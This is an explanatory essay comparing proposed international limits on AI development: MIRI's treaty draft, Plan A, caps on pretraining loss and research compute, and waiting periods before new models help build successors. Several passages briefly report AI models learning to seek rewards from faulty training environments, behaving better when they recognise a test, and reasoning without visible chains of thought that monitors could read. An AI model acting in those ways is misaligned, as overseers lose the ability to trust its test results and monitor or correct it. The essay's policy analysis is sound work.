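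*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December 1 review by a self-described non-expert, reached a similar conclusion. With today's monitoring tools, a treaty to stop AI training would probably mean shutting down data centers, and better tools would let them restart. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for those tools before they negotiate, since few people would support a treaty that shut down hospital software and customer service along with AI training.

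The AI Futures Project has since proposed a smaller first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, for safety research and for serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Companies could do this without a treaty, and the reports would show how much research depends on compute, which is the information both proposals need most.

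The two groups disagree about how long the limits should last. MIRI would keep them until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Its suggested conditions for lifting them include years of demonstrated success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI thinks a five-year pause would reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

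Plan A has a deadline because it predicts that the agreement will weaken over time. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran only about two years. Hidden projects will make progress, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university-sized cluster train a dangerous model. Alexander thinks stopping that completely might require authoritarian measures. Waiting also has a downside, since advanced AI might help prevent other disasters such as pandemics or nuclear war. Plan A would therefore use the time to solve alignment as quickly as is safe. It allows for a longer wait after 2040 if necessary, but by then, in its scenario, well-aligned AI controls the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons.

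The main advantage of MIRI's conditions is that they are tied to the actual danger, but they are vague. Experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and nobody has defined a sufficient record of success. If one government thought the conditions had been met and the other didn't, the first would have to keep waiting or quit the agreement. A fixed end date is clearer, but it may arrive before alignment is solved, and both governments would prepare to race again as it approached.

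Negotiators could combine the two by fixing the length of the first period in the treaty and setting up a new organization at its start to specify, by the end of the period, how AI development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. The negotiators wouldn't have to write conditions for technology that doesn't exist yet, and the organization would have several years of evidence to draw on. Its members could still fail to agree, so the treaty would need a default. If the limits lapsed without agreement, a government that wanted to race would only have to block a decision, and a government that benefited from the halt could prolong it the same way if the limits continued by default.

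How the limits end also matters because they create an overhang, meaning capability that developers could quickly realize once the limits were gone. MIRI's draft leaves existing data centers standing. If the 10^24 FLOP limit ended overnight, the owner of the Colossus 2 site, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about three and a half days. A government that quit the treaty could do the same.

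MIRI considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this because it thinks inspectors can monitor the chips and because people benefit from running existing models on them. Instead, the draft would let the executive council cap annual chip production to keep the stock from growing too large. It would also allow members to sabotage or bomb data centers as a last resort if someone tried to build superintelligence.

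Plan A would hold back less capability than MIRI's draft, because its limit rises in steps and companies use what they are allowed to build. But an early collapse could be worse, because companies in many countries would have large data centers and the best published methods, and the race would resume with more competitors than before. The AI Futures Project's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction," in which each side can disable the other's chips if the deal breaks down. That threat would cover the inspected data centers, whose locations both governments know. The hidden 1.5%, which the threat would not reach, would become far more valuable once the other chips were disabled.

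## Late-2026 proposals to limit models and research instead of hardware

In November and December 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project proposed limits on the parts of AI development that change fastest. One would cap how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Others would cap the computing power a company uses for research, or make the company wait before a new model helps build the next one. All are proposals for companies or American law. Before putting one in a treaty, governments would need to know whether the limit would still mean the same thing as methods change, whether a rival could verify compliance, and how often they would have to renegotiate it.

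### A cap on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Developers measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to "chocolate", then

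loss = −ln(p)

A model that gave "chocolate" a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 on that token, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. The developer averages the loss over every token in a long test text. (Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale, as e raised to the power of the average loss.)

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, according to 机器之心. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. The three models assigned the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 40%, 47% and 48%, respectively.

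Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would cross a limit and set the next one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI employees said afterward that the idea was not yet a specific proposal.

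Such a limit is attractive because better pretraining methods don't weaken it. If a company learns to reach a given loss with a tenth of the compute, the same limit still applies to its model, whereas a compute threshold would let the company train a much better one.

### How fast the loss is falling

Cotra and Denain, of METR, got their sevenfold figure by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, by early February 2027, instead of the almost year and a half it would take at the older rate.

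That doesn't mean AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. METR put the acceleration at anywhere from 4 to 10 times, and scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index did not speed up by a similar amount, 机器之心 reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a possible reason on December 5. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from a long answer.

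gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a simpler explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once. This fits an observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's test set is small, and that its figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement error.

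Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on December 4, show a much smaller acceleration. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.023 a year from then to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. So much of OpenAI's acceleration may be recovery from its earlier trouble. Anthropic's unreleased models have improved faster, though, with loss falling from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November.

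### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
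| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different scales, so OpenAI's 0.9 and Anthropic's 0.28 are not comparable.)

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In a smaller reversal at Anthropic, an unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score.

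A loss limit therefore remains effective as pretraining improves, but not as reinforcement learning improves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research as well as the best humans. That AI could then help build more capable systems without anyone exceeding the limit.

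### Raising the loss on purpose

Companies normally want a low pretraining loss, but a company near a legal limit would want a higher one. Kaplan describes several ways to raise the loss without making the finished model worse, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines near the end of pretraining, or training toward additional goals besides predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so raising it would hardly hurt the company. A company could lower its score on a general test of the finished model only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

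In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be highly capable, but its average loss would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They might also disagree about what counts as cheating, since a company could have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

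Even honest companies need to measure loss on a common scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one treats the word as a single token and the other as two, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

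Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han did not use loss to compare their models because each was trained on a different collection of text. An English test could make a Chinese model trained mostly on Chinese text look weaker than it is. But Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies.

Rival governments might find it easier to measure the loss than to rule out manipulation. Inspectors could run the test in a sealed area of the chip, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for other tests, and release only the average loss, which reveals little about how the model works. Ruling out manipulation would require access to training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

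### Whether the limit would make training riskier

If governments capped only pretraining, Kaplan expects companies to use smaller pretrained models and much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with rewards. A mistake in one can teach a model to seek rewards instead of doing what people want, and the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

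Anthropic also compared four models that went through post-training at the same time. Those with stronger pretraining behaved somewhat better in automated tests for misaligned behavior. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2, which scored highest at recognizing that it was being tested, may have behaved better partly for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Both risks are plausible, and a company whose business depends on strong pretraining has an interest in which one regulators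 take more seriously.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the general capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much of that work people still do. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting such evaluators, according to 机器之心.

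This set of measures would cover both o3 and GPT-4.5 but would need more upkeep. Models outgrow benchmarks within a few years, so somebody would have to keep adding new ones to the capability score. Two governments would have to agree on each replacement, knowing that some tests favor one country's models.

### Unused algorithms

A cap on pretraining loss also creates an overhang, because companies could keep looking for better methods even though they couldn't yet use them to train a stronger pretrained model. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold during a one-year cap, a company could start a run with six times the effective compute as soon as the cap ended, without any new chips. If its training compute had also grown fivefold, as in recent years, the increase would be thirtyfold. Before the cap ended, someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and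 use them first.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support a loss limit. An overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and governments could lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which would shrink the overhang but bring back the problem MIRI faces of telling which research is forbidden.

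Delaying training achieves little when research continues. Anthropic, for example, has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer.

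### Capping the compute used for research

The verified reports on computing power that Lifland proposed in November could also support a limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the reporting might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what code or model it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate work that makes AI more capable from other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

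A cap would limit the share that goes to capability research, which covers experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with these tasks. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company's allocation might change.

| Use of the company's compute | Without a cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
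| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

In a version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay is too short to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate something lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

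The estimate looks reasonable under the formula used earlier for Anthropic, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45. Going from 66% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the research compute. If the amount of research labor stayed the same, research would slow to about half its former pace, so something a year away would take two years. The slowdown could be larger, since AIs that do research run on the same chips.

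Unlike a loss limit, this cap covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning and slows the discovery of new algorithms. But because it is a percentage, it allows more research whenever the company buys chips. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, in less than two years 15% of a company's chips would provide as much computing power as 66% does today. Governments would have to lower the percentage regularly or also cap total chips. The cap also creates an overhang, because a company that left the agreement could move its chips back to research almost immediately.

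Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company might label capability research as something else or do the work on another company's chips. They believe that additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%.

Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research fails if a company has hidden computing power, so auditors must verify how many chips the company has as well as what they are doing. A rival government would therefore need the chip register first. The logs would be even more sensitive than the register because they would identify research projects and could include code and customers' conversations. A government would probably accept only auditors it trusted not to pass the logs on.

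### Making new models wait

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, one of five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each of its models that advances the frontier.

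During the wait, the company could test the new model and continue its research with older ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

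Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could not control, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Häggström also criticizes Anthropic for making the longer wait conditional on similar commitments from competitors. But the 14-day wait at least lets a company learn what such a rule involves in practice.

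A waiting period has the unusual advantage of becoming stricter when progress speeds up. Anthropic's capability score rose by about 10 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its unreleased models gained about as much in the three months from August to November 2026. A 60-day wait would have held research back by about 2.6 points in the earlier period and 7 points in the later one.

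Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a significantly more capable model, and a company could make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold. It could also say that a model was still in training while using it to produce data for its successor. These loopholes would matter more as companies updated their models continuously instead of releasing separate generations.

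Checking the rule requires much of the same information as checking a research cap. Lifland notes that auditors would have to know which model was running on which chips, and make sure staff weren't doing the forbidden research through the version sold to customers or through another company's model. A foreign inspector could more easily confirm that a data center was off for 60 days than confirm that none of its agents were working on the next model.

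### What a treaty version would need

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei intends his principles as a minimum for American law, with states free to go further in most areas. Dean and Larsen propose that companies start by putting their disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Neither arrangement would bind Chinese companies or give foreign governments the right to inspect American ones.

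People disagree about how much that matters. Amodei wants coordination with China but thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, domestic rules could add months for safety work and test inspection methods, but they would not be enough.

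The choice of limit would also affect what each country gave up. A common ceiling on loss would let China catch up with the United States before having to stop, so China might accept it more readily than a freeze on chips. The United States would give up its lead in pretraining. If the United States had nine times as many chips as China, applying the same 15% cap on research compute to both countries would still leave it with nine times as much research compute. A waiting period would mainly restrict whichever country was ahead, because only that country's newest models would be significantly better than any earlier model.

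A treaty would also have to cover publishing model weights. If a Chinese company published a new model's weights 11 days after launch, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 60-day wait would bind only the company, and everyone else could use the model for research. The simplest remedy would be to delay publication by the same 60 days.

Each limit would have to be renegotiated differently. Once negotiators settled the definitions, a waiting period could stay at 60 days for years, though they would need to update the definitions as training changed. A research cap would need a schedule that allowed for growth in the number of chips. A loss limit would need a new decision at every milestone, and Pachocki's first window may be only months away. If both governments had to agree that monitoring was good enough to continue, each would have a veto, as in MIRI's draft. If an independent body decided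 instead, it would have to rule on a question that experts have not settled.
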